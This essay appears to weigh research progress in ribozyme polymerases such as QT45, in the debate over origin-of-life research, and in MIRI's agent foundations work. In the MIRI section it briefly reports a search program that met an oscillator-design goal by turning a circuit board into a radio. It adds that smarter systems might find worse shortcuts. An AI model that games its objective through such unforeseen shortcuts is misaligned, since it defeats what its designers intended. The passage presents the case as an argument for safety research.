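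In 1993 David Bartel and Szostak used this technique to look for RNA that joins two other RNA strands. They started from about 10¹⁵ sequences, each with 220 random letters. The work led to the *class I ligase*, which speeds up the joining reaction about ten million times, according to *RNA Synthesis by in Vitro Selected Ribozymes for Recreating an RNA World*. The ligase makes only one join, but copying consists of many joins of the same kind, and by 1996 Bartel's group had redesigned it to add six letters to a primer.

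In 2001 they removed the parts that tied the ligase to one target, attached a new stretch of random RNA, and selected again. The result was a *polymerase*, an RNA that can copy a range of other RNAs letter by letter. Most of the later improvements came from two laboratories, Philipp Holliger's in Cambridge, England, and Gerald Joyce's in California. *Cryo-EM of a nucleotide-polymerizing ribozyme enables its predictive improvement* (Szokoli, Hingey and colleagues) traces the main line of descent. For the last four ribozymes, the table gives the size range of the whole family, as reported in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026).

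| Ribozyme | Year | Size in letters | What it could copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class I ligase | 1993 | Selected from RNAs with 220 random letters | Nothing; it joins two strands |
| First polymerase from the ligase and new random RNA | 2001 | About 200 | Up to 14 letters |
| tC19Z | 2011 | Under 200 | 95 letters; also a hammerhead, a small ribozyme that cuts RNA |
| A polymerase evolved further | 2013 | About 200 | Over 200 letters, on favorable templates |
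| 24-3 | 2016 | 150–300 | Templates that fold up; both strands of short RNAs, repeatedly |
| 38-6 | 2020 | 150–300 | A working version of the class I ligase |
| 52-2 | 2021 | 150–300 | A working version of the class I ligase, at full length |
| 71-89 | 2024 | 150–300 | The same, and a population of hammerheads over many generations |

The length of RNA that a ribozyme could copy rose from 6 letters in 1996 to more than 200 in 2013, when a ribozyme first made a copy longer than itself. But the long copies depended on the sequence of the template, as Higgs notes, and the ribozyme could not copy its own sequence. Anyone judging by length alone would have thought that self-copying had arrived or was about to.

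In the next eleven years the polymerases improved in ways that matter more than length. *Witnessing the structural evolution of an RNA enzyme* (Portillo, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reported a full-length copy of the polymerase's own ancestor, the ligase. According to the Salk Institute's *Modeling the origins of life*, the 71-89 ribozyme copied hammerheads accurately enough that they kept working and evolved fitter sequences. A funder could reasonably have been impressed by these advances, but no ribozyme in the table can copy itself.

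Size was part of the reason. The best accuracy that Gianni and colleagues cite for a relative of these ribozymes is 97.4% per letter. If errors are independent, about 0.5% of the copies of a 200-letter ribozyme would be perfect (0.974²⁰⁰), compared with 31% for a 45-letter ribozyme. Shape also matters, because a ribozyme works by folding tightly, and a tightly folded strand is a poor template.

Some of the changes that made the polymerases better at copying other RNA also made them harder to copy. Bartel's group had to add a section to turn the ligase into a polymerase, and a more recent version has another section that clamps it around the template. The proxy measure therefore partly conflicted with the goal, because researchers could increase the length copied by making the ribozyme larger, which also gave it more of itself to copy.

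### Starting again from random RNA

Most groups kept improving the polymerases they had. *In the beginning*, Highfield's article for London's Science Museum, describes three decades of work focused mostly on one lineage. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Bridging the gap from chemistry to life*, many researchers also assumed that only large RNAs could do this kind of copying, because nobody had found a small one. The failure to find one was weak evidence if most searches had started from a large ribozyme.

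Around 2020, Edoardo Gianni was finishing a PhD in Holliger's group and wanted a distraction from writing his thesis. He told Highfield that he decided to "take a bit of a gamble" and look for a polymerase in short random RNAs. The experiments produced nothing for three months.

He and his colleagues used pools with random stretches of only 20, 30 or 40 letters, about 1.2 × 10¹³ sequences in all, roughly a hundredth of the number Bartel and Szostak had started with. To make the task easier, the team worked in ice at −7 °C, where the growing crystals concentrate the RNA in small pockets of liquid and the cold helps to preserve it. They also supplied the letters as *triplets*, three nucleotides already joined, which bind the template better than single letters and help to keep it unfolded.

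At first the RNAs had to make only one join. In later rounds they had to add more and more triplets, on templates that the researchers kept changing. After 11 rounds the group had three small RNAs that could copy RNA and did not resemble one another. They introduced random mutations into all three and ran seven more rounds. The best RNA had 51 letters, and the group trimmed it to 45 with almost no loss of activity. They named the shorter version QT45, for "Quite Tiny".

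Gianni and colleagues estimate that a random sequence has about a 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ chance of folding into a ribozyme of the QT type. At that rate, their pools would contain about 0.001 of them on average, so they would have been very lucky to find one if it were the only small RNA that could copy RNA. They propose that many different small RNAs can do it, which is more likely, and the two other motifs support this. Part of the gap may also come from basing the estimate on the evolved ribozyme, since the cruder version in the original pool may have been more common.

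Holliger's group had learned the benefits of ice and triplets by working on descendants of the class I ligase, so the field's thirty years on large ribozymes were not simply wasted. Someone who searched short random RNAs in 1995 without ice and triplets might well have found nothing, and would have taken that as a reason to stay with large ribozymes.

### How close QT45 comes to copying itself

QT45 has made both of the strands that self-copying requires, but in separate reactions. In the first, it made its complement, acting as both catalyst and template. A ribozyme has to be folded to work and unfolded to be copied, so the group chose a triplet concentration at which some molecules were in each state. They supplied all 64 possible triplets, so QT45 could add a wrong one at any step. After 72 days, the yield of the complement was 0.24%, with 94.1% of letters correct.

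If each letter independently has a 94.1% chance of being right, the share of perfect 45-letter copies should be

0.941⁴⁵ ≈ 6.5%

Gianni and colleagues measured 10.9%. The difference suggests that errors tend to cluster in the same strands, which leaves more of the other strands perfect. One likely cause is that QT45 adds three letters at a time, so a single wrong triplet can contain two or three wrong letters. Even so, a 0.24% yield, of which 10.9% is perfect, gives only about one perfect complement for every 3,800 templates.

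In the second reaction, QT45 used the complement as a template to make copies of itself, with a yield of 0.17% in 72 days. About 43% of these copies were perfect, but this result is not comparable with the first reaction's, because this time the group supplied only the pieces that belong in the sequence. They also had to include one ready-made piece of six letters.

That piece was necessary because QT45 and its complement match along their whole length, so they readily form a double strand in which neither can do anything useful. Adding more QT45 to speed up the reaction made this worse. To check whether QT45 was simply too weak a catalyst, the group tried 5TU, a much larger polymerase from the old lineage. 5TU copied the template efficiently when QT45 was absent, but not when it was present. The six-letter piece binds the template more firmly than a triplet does and keeps part of it free.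 This pairing between strands is the last problem on Szostak's 2012 list, and replacing the chemistry with a ribozyme did not remove it.

Nobody has yet got QT45 to copy itself in a repeating cycle, in which it makes its complement, the strands separate, and the complement serves as the template for more QT45. In one encouraging experiment, QT45 copied both strands of another RNA, used as a model, in a single mixture that went through changes of acidity, freezing and thawing. But a cycle also has to produce new ribozymes faster than the old ones break down. QT45 has a half-life of about 117 days under the group's standard conditions, so about a third of it would be lost in 72 days. The self-copying reactions used much less magnesium, so the actual loss was probably smaller, but yields of around 0.2% are far too low to replace it.

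Accuracy would have to improve as well. In a model based on the measured effects of mutations, Gianni and colleagues found that working versions of QT45 would make up less than 0.5% of the population at the ribozyme's present accuracy. At 97.4%, which a larger ribozyme has already reached, they would make up about 12%. That gain in accuracy seems fairly modest for a ribozyme that has been through only 18 rounds of selection.

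QT45 also relies on triplets to copy itself. It can add single nucleotides, but less well, and Szokoli and colleagues note that no polymerase ribozyme can yet copy itself from single nucleotides. How much this matters is debatable. The origin of the triplets would need explaining, but a pond that produced nucleotides might well have contained short strands too, and QT45 still works with some mixtures of triplets and single nucleotides.

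Higgs thinks QT45 shows that ribozymes can replicate themselves, and he rates this part of the case for an RNA world "Very Strong". Gianni and colleagues more cautiously describe two key reactions of a cycle that still needs better yields and accuracy, and their wording fits the results better. Higgs also notes that QT45 is about as long as the longest sequence his simulations of the virtual circular genome could preserve, so chemical copying might just have been able to sustain a small polymerase until it took over. Chemical copying and copying by ribozymes looked like alternatives in 2012, but they may turn out to be stages of the same process.

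### The old lineage in 2026

Work on the class I ligase's descendants continued after QT45 appeared. In August 2026 Szokoli and colleagues published a detailed three-dimensional structure of tC19Z, a ribozyme Holliger's group had made fifteen years earlier. Earlier attempts to determine the structures of such ribozymes had failed, so Szokoli's group attached tC19Z to a larger, more rigid RNA that is easier to image with an electron microscope.

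They found that the ribozyme was interfering with itself. One end of tC19Z is supposed to hold on to the template, but in the structure its first three letters had paired with another part of the ribozyme. Researchers had unintentionally created the matching run of letters when they shortened an earlier version.

Szokoli and colleagues changed one letter of the ribozyme to break the unwanted pairing, and one letter of the template to match. They predicted that either change alone would slow the reaction and that both together would speed it up. The ribozyme change alone made the first addition about four times slower, and the template change alone made it at least nineteen times slower. With both changes, it was 1.6 times faster than with the original sequences.

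The gain is small, applies only to the first letter added, and requires an altered template. Laboratory evolution had already disrupted the same pairing in some of tC19Z's descendants. But the researchers found their improvement by studying the structure and working out what to change, without screening or selection, and they hope to use the same method on the places where polymerases stall or make mistakes.

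Two weeks later, a group that includes Joyce described another polymerase from the lineage with its template, primer and an incoming nucleotide in place (Strutzenberg, Horning and colleagues, 2026, *Structure of an RNA polymerase ribozyme replication complex*). Its parts are arranged much like those of the protein enzymes that copy DNA and RNA in living cells, although nobody had designed it to resemble them.

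## The dispute over whether origin-of-life research is advancing

Chemists can now make RNA's building blocks from simple compounds, and a ribozyme of 45 letters can copy both of its own strands, though only in separate reactions. Neither was possible in 1960. Some researchers conclude that the field is advancing well. Others, who know the same experiments, think it is hardly closer to explaining how life began than it was in 1953. Both sides mostly accept the reported results but disagree about how much progress they represent.

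### Toy domains

Bains (2020), in *Getting Beyond the Toy Domain*, argued that almost all of the field's successes are in toy domains, simplified settings in which a method works for reasons that do not carry over to the real problem. Bains, who works at a biotechnology company and at MIT, took the idea from the history of artificial intelligence.

His main example is SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd described in 1972. A user gave instructions in ordinary English, and SHRDLU planned how to move simulated blocks, pyramids, balls and boxes. If the user asked it to put the ball in the large box, SHRDLU identified the large box among the three and removed a pyramid that was in the way. It also resolved ambiguous instructions by using the reading that fitted the simulated objects. For example, "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean to move the pyramid that is on the block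 into the box, or to move the pyramid onto the block that is in the box.

SHRDLU could settle such questions only because its world contained a few kinds of object and it had an exact record of where each one was. Nobody could give it a record like that for a kitchen, so it was a smaller step toward machines that could understand people than it had seemed. Winograd knew that his blocks were a simplification, but hoped that what he learned from them would help with real conversation. According to Bains, it mostly did not. Faster computers could not help, because the algorithms were unsuited to a larger world.

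Bains thinks prebiotic chemists are in the same position. They take pure samples of a few chemicals that may have existed on the early Earth as traces among thousands of others. They let these react under conditions that may also have existed, and stop when the yield is highest. On the early Earth, the ingredients and intermediates would have reacted with one another and with everything else. He says that chemists who let a realistic mixture react freely get tar.

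He illustrates this with a calculation. David Deamer, whose book Bains was reviewing, thinks life began in volcanic hot springs, where pools repeatedly dried out and refilled. Drying can join amino acids into chains, and Deamer mentioned a chain of 15 that can form a pore in a membrane. Bains estimated the yield from drying the mix of small organic molecules found in the Murchison meteorite, rather than a pure sample. About 5 parts in 10¹⁰ would become chains of 15 amino acids in any order, and fewer than 2 parts in 10¹⁵ would become chains that might form a pore. A gram of the mixture would therefore give fewer than a million possible pores for the billions of membrane bubbles in Deamer's scheme.

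Bains fairly reports the chemists' reply that nobody believes the early Earth supplied reagents 99% pure. They study clean reactions first to learn how they work, then move toward messier mixtures. Bains answers that they have solved a small part of the problem "in an unrealistic way" that others cannot build on, so the solution has little chance of fitting into the whole.

This disagreement is partly about facts, because chemists can test whether a clean reaction still works when they add other ingredients. Adding phosphate from the start helped Sutherland's 2009 nucleotide synthesis. Salt water normally prevents fatty acids from forming membranes, but Bains himself mentions that they can do so if amino acids bind to them. Preiner, Asche and colleagues (2020) note in *The Future of Origin of Life Research* that membranes of mixed ingredients withstand extreme salt and acidity much better.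 Deamer has produced layered membranes with material from the Murchison meteorite. But Sutherland's group could not make its building blocks in one pot, and Deamer still needed pure nucleotides to make anything resembling RNA. On this evidence, membrane formation works fairly well in messy mixtures, but the synthesis of particular molecules mostly does not.

The comparison with AI also offers some encouragement. Winograd's approach failed, but computers can now handle ordinary English using very different methods. A funder who concluded from SHRDLU's limits that the goal was unreachable would have been wrong.

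Bains does not want the field to give up either. He thinks it is at least fifty years too early, and that it needs much larger experiments and fundamentally new ideas. Deamer's apparatus, which tests 24 combinations of conditions at once, is a small start on larger experiments. To illustrate the need for new ideas, Bains recalls the nineteenth-century astronomers who tried to explain why the sun shines. Their theories were careful and quantitative, but they were wrong because nobody yet knew about nuclear fusion. Bains admits that he does not know what idea origin-of-life research is missing, which makes his call for new ideas hard for a funder to follow.

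Garte (2025), a toxicologist at Rutgers University, goes further in *Life from Chemistry* and thinks that seventy years without substantial progress suggest a "paradigm failure", and that the answer may lie outside known chemistry and physics. Bains rejects the call for new physics. We would also expect a long wait if the problem were simply very hard, so the wait gives little support to Garte's explanation in particular.

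### Tour's demand for realistic conditions

James Tour, a synthetic chemist at Rice University, is harsher than Bains. In *Time Out* (Tour, 2019), he wrote that the goal is as distant as it was in 1952. He says researchers buy highly purified chemicals, mix them at high concentrations in a chosen order, and publish bold claims about the origin of life. He asked them to pause, agree on standards for judging the work, and openly admit which problems remain.

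Tour later applied his own standard to a single paper in *Inference* (2022), the journal that had published his earlier essay. Ramanarayanan Krishnamurthy's group at the Scripps Research Institute had joined DNA's building blocks into chains of four to six units, and Krishnamurthy called this an important step toward a chemical model of how life began. Tour had five objections:

1. The group bought its building blocks, which came from living things and were all of one mirror form.
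2. It used them as a paste with a drop of water, without explaining how they could have become so concentrated on the early Earth.
3. It activated them with a reagent called diamidophosphate. Tour followed the citations for this reagent back through papers from 2017, 2000, 1986 and 1957, and found no recipe that would have worked on the early Earth.
4. The paste contained none of the other molecules that would have stopped the chains from growing.
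5. When the chains include RNA units, some links can form at the wrong position, and the group did not discuss this.

The third objection is particularly useful. A chemist who buys an ingredient can show that a step works if the ingredient is available. That result is worth having, but somebody eventually has to find a prebiotic source for the ingredient, and a chain of citations can hide the fact that nobody has.

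But Tour's demand, if applied at every step, would rule out work that later proved useful. It would have discredited the 2003 experiment by Sutherland's group, which started from an arabinose compound with no known source on the early Earth. The 2009 synthesis roughly filled that gap. If the group had waited for a realistic source before trying the later steps, it might not have known what to look for.

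Tour also understates what researchers have achieved. In 2022 he wrote that no RNA had duplicated more than 7% of itself. That figure fits the first polymerase ribozyme of 2001, but by 2013 another ribozyme had copied a sequence longer than its own, though it had not copied itself. Researchers can agree on standards without pausing their work, and the pause would not help them find the missing ingredients.

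### Whether strict tests of plausibility would help

Two researchers at the University of Copenhagen fear that strict standards would do harm. In *Who Decides What Is Prebiotically Plausible?* (2025), they note that life could have begun at any time in a period of about 700 million years. The early Earth probably had places below freezing and above 100 °C, and both acidic and alkaline water. Insisting on one set of realistic conditions is therefore largely guesswork.

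Orgel proposed three rules for a prebiotic synthesis. The starting materials should have been available in adequate amounts, the reactions should run in water or without a solvent, and the yields should be significant. He also admitted that "prebiotic" was an "elastic term", and that chemists partly decide what is plausible. Even the rule about yields is uncertain, because laboratory experiments usually last hours or days. A reaction too slow to notice in that time might matter over thousands of years, although the product would also have longer to break down.

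The Copenhagen researchers defend clean experiments as baselines that show what simple ingredients can do. They also want messy experiments, in which several ingredients react for long periods under changing conditions and nobody purifies anything along the way. But they concede to Tour that, with enough control, chemists can apparently make almost any compound. If that is right, making one more compound is weak evidence about the early Earth, since the chemists would probably have succeeded whether or not nature had done the same. The evidence is stronger when chemists give up some control, or when a reaction also produces something useful that they did not plan, as when Sutherland's cyanide chemistry produced precursors of amino acids.

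The Copenhagen researchers would judge work mainly by the clarity and robustness of its methods, results and reasoning, rather than by strict plausibility. This would protect unusual ideas from hostile reviewers, but it would not help a funder choose between two well-run projects.

### Single steps and whole paths

A reaction can also be realistic but have nothing to do with how life began. Lane and Xavier (2024) wrote in a *Nature* comment, *To unravel the origin of life*, that findings can be "true but irrelevant". Miller made amino acids with sparks, and similar chemistry can occur in hot springs on the seafloor, in pools containing cyanide, and in space. Life cannot have needed all of these. For each result, Lane and Xavier want to know what happens next on the way to a cell.

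Lane and Xavier compare two complete accounts of how life began and find different problems in each. In the first, cyanide chemistry supplies nucleotides to a pond, and repeated drying joins them into RNA. But each drying shuffles the sequences, so a useful combination disappears before natural selection can preserve it. Cyanide chemistry also looks nothing like the metabolism of living cells, so evolution would have had to replace every step. In the second account, which they favor, carbon dioxide and hydrogen react in the pores of deep-sea vents and feed a network of reactions resembling metabolism. But these gases are not very reactive, and nobody has made the whole network run without enzymes.

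A complete account helps by showing which negative results would matter. Lane and Xavier give the example of cofactors, small molecules that help enzymes and can often speed up the same reactions without the enzymes. In the simplest version of the vent account, all biochemistry starts from carbon dioxide. If chemists find they cannot make cofactors from carbon dioxide without already having cofactors, that version is wrong, and cyanide chemistry might have supplied the cofactors instead. Lane and Xavier advise researchers to test the simplest idea "to destruction first" and to publish the failures with the exact conditions.

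They are less strict with the vent account as a whole. They say the framework would need to be modified if serious attempts to make RNA under the required conditions fail, but they name no result that would make them abandon its core. Lakatos expected scientists to modify a protective belt in this way, and it may be reasonable. Preiner and colleagues, who include Xavier, wrote in 2020 that virtually all hypotheses about the origin of life are impossible to falsify, so a funder who waits for one of these accounts to be refuted could wait a very long time.

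### Mathis and Smith's finish lines

Cole Mathis of Arizona State University and Harrison Smith of the Earth-Life Science Institute in Tokyo blame the way researchers state their goals. In *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025), they take "life in the lab" as an example. Scientists have no agreed definition of life, so a team might find it harder to convince everyone else that it had made life than to make it. For the same reason, nobody can say whether the field is half or a tenth of the way there. Planetary scientists have to agree on objectives before a space mission launches, but laboratory chemists face no comparable requirement.

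They propose that NASA fund work toward *finish lines*, which are goals that everyone can agree a team has or has not reached. They took the idea partly from AI researchers, who could not define intelligence either but made progress on benchmarks. They suggest five to start with, and hope the results will help the field drop some lines of work.

One of the five is to make complex molecules in a single pot from ingredients with one carbon atom each. Complexity is measured by the *assembly index*, roughly the fewest joining steps needed to build a molecule when parts already built can be reused. The amino acid tryptophan, with an index of 14, is among the most complex molecules that researchers have seen from lifeless chemistry, and the evidence so far suggests that molecules above 15 occur in detectable amounts only where there is life. The same conditions must also produce other complex molecules,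 so a team cannot win by tuning the reaction to make just one. The single-pot requirement would address some of Bains's and Tour's complaints, since nobody could purify the intermediates.

Mathis and Smith do not explain what failure here would mean. Repeated failure would support the use of complex molecules as a sign of life on other planets, an idea that Mathis helped develop. Garte already cites that research as implying that lifeless chemistry never makes ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. But a funder could not tell from such failure which origin-of-life program to stop.

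A second finish line is an experiment in which apparently identical starting conditions lead to very different mixtures of products. Differences too small to measure would have to grow and then become fixed. If nobody can design such a system, Mathis and Smith say, conditions on a planet completely determine its biochemistry. If somebody can, the exact conditions on the early Earth matter less than researchers now suppose, which would weaken the case for requiring every experiment to reproduce them. The first conclusion is too strong, because chemists might fail only because they chose the wrong system.

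The goal with the most at stake for a funder is to evolve an RNA system that uses DNA. Researchers could try to evolve one ribozyme that copies RNA catalysts into DNA and another that copies them back. If life began with RNA, some change of this kind must have happened. Mathis and Smith argue that if gradual selection cannot produce it, further work on the chemistry of an RNA world is irrelevant to how life began on Earth. But it is difficult to establish from failed experiments that selection cannot produce it. For decades nobody had found a small ribozyme that copied RNA, until a kind of search that others had neglected produced QT45.

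Everyone can see when a team reaches a clearly defined goal, but they can tell that it has failed only if they agreed in advance how much time and effort should be enough. Mathis and Smith set no such limits, so a team could miss any of these goals indefinitely without anyone having to drop a line of work.

They leave out the most ambitious goals, such as an RNA that copies itself, a genetic code that arises spontaneously, and a self-sustaining chemical cycle that takes up carbon without enzymes. They argue that the field already pursues these, and that smaller goals, measurable with present methods, will do more to drive progress. That makes sense for a prize, but it leaves the largest programs without an agreed test, which they also need. Higgs made a stronger claim for QT45 than the group that discovered it did, and a test written beforehand could have settled which description was right.

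### What NASA and early-career researchers have done since

Mathis and Smith asked NASA to collect more finish lines from researchers and to reward teams that reach them. NASA was then preparing a ten-year strategy for astrobiology, the study of life in the universe. It drew the strategy's nine subject areas from 130 papers that researchers had sent in. NASA (2026) released a summary of the draft for comment in June. The chapter on how chemistry led to life has seven findings, and none is a finish line. In one, for example, NASA recommends research on environments in which early metabolism and long molecules could have developed together.

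The summary also states that the strategy will not rank priorities or prescribe funding, but it does call for a mid-decade review of progress. Without agreed targets, the reviewers will have to decide for themselves what counts as progress, and they could easily disagree in the same way as Bains and the chemists.

NASA plans to present the final version in December 2026. In *NASA Is Forfeiting Its Global Astrobiology Leadership*, Cowing (2026), who runs the website Astrobiology.com, called the effort "a wish list devoid of any cogent strategy". He expects the findings to be moot because NASA seems to be spreading astrobiology across its other science programs. Cowing is one critic reacting to presentations he found unclear, but his criticism fits the document, which doesn't commit NASA to anything.

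The Origin of Life Early-Career Network, an international group of younger scientists, has concentrated on methods instead. In *What it takes to solve the origins of life* (April 2026), Asche, Bautista and colleagues surveyed the field's techniques without judging its progress. They call for common standards for data, software and experimental procedures, and want to focus on whether results are technically valid, not on "conceptual narratives".

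Mathis, Smith and Xavier all co-wrote the review. Its emphasis is rather different from the advice Xavier gave with Lane two years earlier, which was to place each finding in a wider account of life's origin. The two approaches are compatible, and common standards would make it easier to compare failed experiments from different laboratories. But a technically valid result can still be irrelevant in Lane and Xavier's sense, so standards alone are not enough to decide which experiments are worth funding.

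### Three meanings of success

People disagree about whether the field is succeeding partly because they want different things from it. But even if they all had the same goal, Bains and the chemists he criticizes would still disagree about whether clean reactions can lead to messy ones.

Some chemists define success as showing that a chemistry is possible. By this measure the record since 1960 is good, because researchers can now make several things they could not before, and anyone with a suitable laboratory can verify this.

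Tour, Bains, and Lane and Xavier mainly want to know how life began, or at least how it could have begun on the early Earth. A new synthesis may be almost no progress toward that goal. Bains adds that the origin of life may have been an extraordinary fluke. We could only find ourselves on a planet where it happened, so our existence does not show that it was likely. If it was a fluke, a search for steps that happen easily could miss an improbable step that was essential.

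Making life in a laboratory is a separate goal. Bartlett and Wong (2023), in *Emergence, Construction, or Unlikely?*, suggest that chemists might learn to make life reliably even if it hardly ever arises in nature. The chemists could force a step that is nearly impossible on a planet, as industrial chemists learned to turn nitrogen from the air into fertilizer. This would be a historic achievement but might reveal little about how life on Earth began.

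Even making every molecule of life would not amount to making life. When researchers sterilize living material with steam under pressure, many of its molecules can remain in one place, but no one knows how to bring it back to life. Bartlett and Wong propose experiments on partly sterilized samples to test whether broken pieces of cells can sometimes reassemble themselves. If they cannot, chemists could synthesize every one of these molecules and still lack whatever turns a collection of molecules into an organism.

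Bartlett and Wong also ask whether 200 years of failure would persuade anyone that science cannot explain the origin of life. They say the answer probably doesn't matter, because researchers will make so many useful discoveries along the way. That can be a good reason to fund the work, but a funder who accepts it should weigh the cost against the value of those discoveries, which is probably much smaller than the value of knowing how life began.

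## MIRI's search for a theory of safe agents

In its research on safe AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided to work on definitions first, because nobody could state mathematically what it would mean for an intelligent agent to reason well, choose well and accept correction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024). They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It has since run two main research programs. The first, *agent foundations*, became its focus in 2013 and produced mostly published mathematics. The second began in 2017, involved much more programming, and stayed mostly secret. MIRI judged the two programs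 several years apart.

### The 2014 agenda

MIRI released its technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in it that good test results would not be enough to show that a very intelligent system was safe. They gave the example of a search program assigned to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned part of a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A smarter system might find shortcuts that nobody could foresee, with far worse results.

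They therefore wanted developers to understand exactly what problem a system is supposed to solve and why the system will solve it. The second part would have to wait until such systems existed, but mathematicians could start on the first part immediately.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search all of it, but programmers can use the idea to understand what a practical chess program should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to provide a similar ideal for intelligence in general. They admitted that engineers often build things before anyone has the theory, but thought this too dangerous when mistakes could kill people.

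### Probabilities for unproved statements

One problem on the agenda shows well what progress looked like. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A computer can settle it, but until then a sensible person would give it a probability of about 10%. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. If A implies B, the theory requires

Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B)

In logic, a true mathematical statement follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. So if the digit is a 7, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. No real reasoner can do this, so an AI system that predicts what a piece of software will do needs probabilities for facts it could work out in principle but has not worked out yet.

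In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein reported mostly unsuccessful attempts. One group had defined an attractive way to assign the probabilities, but two other researchers proved that no computer program could even approximate it. Two more proposals seemed unsatisfactory, and it was unclear which properties a good method should have.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that has many of the properties researchers had asked for. It uses an imaginary stock market in which each statement is a share that pays $1 if true and nothing if false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A slow theorem-prover announces new results each day, and traders look for prices they can exploit. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make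 unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

This condition has many consequences. Suppose a statement costs 40 cents and its opposite costs 50 cents. A trader who doesn't know what the statement means can still buy both for 90 cents, and one of them must pay $1. If such gaps persisted forever, the trader's profits would have no limit, so in a logical inductor the gaps must shrink toward zero. Or suppose a price keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader who never holds more than one share can buy low and sell high each time, again without knowing what the statement means, so every price must eventually settle down.

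Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm for a logical inductor and proved that it behaves well in several other ways. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to claims like the one above. It also learns to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, which is surprising because a statement can refer to its own price, as in "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today". This statement is worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. Traders who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave no stable price, so the method requires them to adjust their trades gradually as the price changes.

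By the standards of 2014, this was clear progress. The agenda's goal was a satisfactory way to assign these probabilities that a limited reasoner could approximate, and now there was a good candidate. Lakatos distrusted theories that their supporters had built up through unconnected repairs, but here many desirable properties followed from a single condition.

But the algorithm was of no practical use. Garrabrant and colleagues called its running time "abysmal", and their theorems describe what happens eventually, with no computable limit on how long that takes. Nobody can direct a logical inductor to focus on one question either.

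For a theory of safe agents, the most serious gap was in decision-making. To choose between actions, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each of them. If the agent is a fixed program, it will take only one, so considering the others means reasoning from a false mathematical statement about its own output. A logical inductor eventually gives a disproved statement a probability of zero, and no theorem guarantees that its beliefs about what would follow from it are sensible. The 2014 agenda had treated a theory of such "what if" questions as essential, and the problem remained open.

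### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder that had made few grants on risks from advanced AI, tried to find out how good MIRI's research was. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months it considered especially noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favored newer staff, because it wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute. Four technical advisors, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the papers. Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

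Reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", although one paper impressed its outside reviewer. The advisors thought the total output was about what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They also generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

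Before the review, MIRI predicted that reviewers probably would not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, Open Philanthropy learned very little from the reviews. Suppose a reviewer would be unimpressed by 90% of programs that are making good progress and by 95% of those that are not. One unimpressed review would then lower the estimated chance that a program is making good progress from 50% to about 49%. But Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative way to measure progress.

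No outside reviewer saw the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Only Dewey and one advisor, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, reviewed it, after a presentation.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Its reasons for giving had little to do with the quality of MIRI's papers. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic of the advisors. MIRI had also drawn attention to the alignment problem early, and the funder valued an unusual approach in a small field. In Laudan's terms, Open Philanthropy considered MIRI's theory worth pursuing at a modest price, though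 it did not accept the theory.

It planned a deeper reassessment after two years. By then it would probably want a case for the research that was stronger and easier to evaluate, good results from MIRI's newer machine-learning agenda, or some other benefit. MIRI later dropped the machine-learning agenda when two researchers left, according to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*.

In October 2017, before the two years were up, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains the change. An outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of similar standing who was so enthusiastic. It had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look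 like a strong endorsement. Its advisors were still skeptical on balance.

On the invented figures above, a reviewer would be impressed by 10% of the good programs and 5% of the others, so even one enthusiastic review would raise a 50% estimate that a program is good to 67%. But a funder who keeps asking reviewers until one is enthusiastic will usually find one. The review does support Open Philanthropy's limited conclusion that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. The new reviewer had also assessed a result that no outside reviewer could read a year earlier, so the funder's opinion could improve without any change in MIRI's rate of progress.

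### The 2017 directions and the secrecy policy

By then MIRI had started its second program. *2018 Update* (Soares 2018) described the program's themes but not its technical content. Developers produce most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to improve its outputs. The resulting systems work, but people find it hard to understand how. MIRI was looking for a different foundation for AI, one that would be as widely applicable but produce systems people could understand and align. It also wanted to test some alignment problems in software.

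Soares, then MIRI's executive director, saw the new program as another approach to the same basic problems. Both programs aimed at what he called *deconfusion*, learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. He expected the new program to grow faster because it could use good engineers, while agent foundations had depended on a rare kind of mathematician. MIRI continued its agent foundations work alongside the new program.

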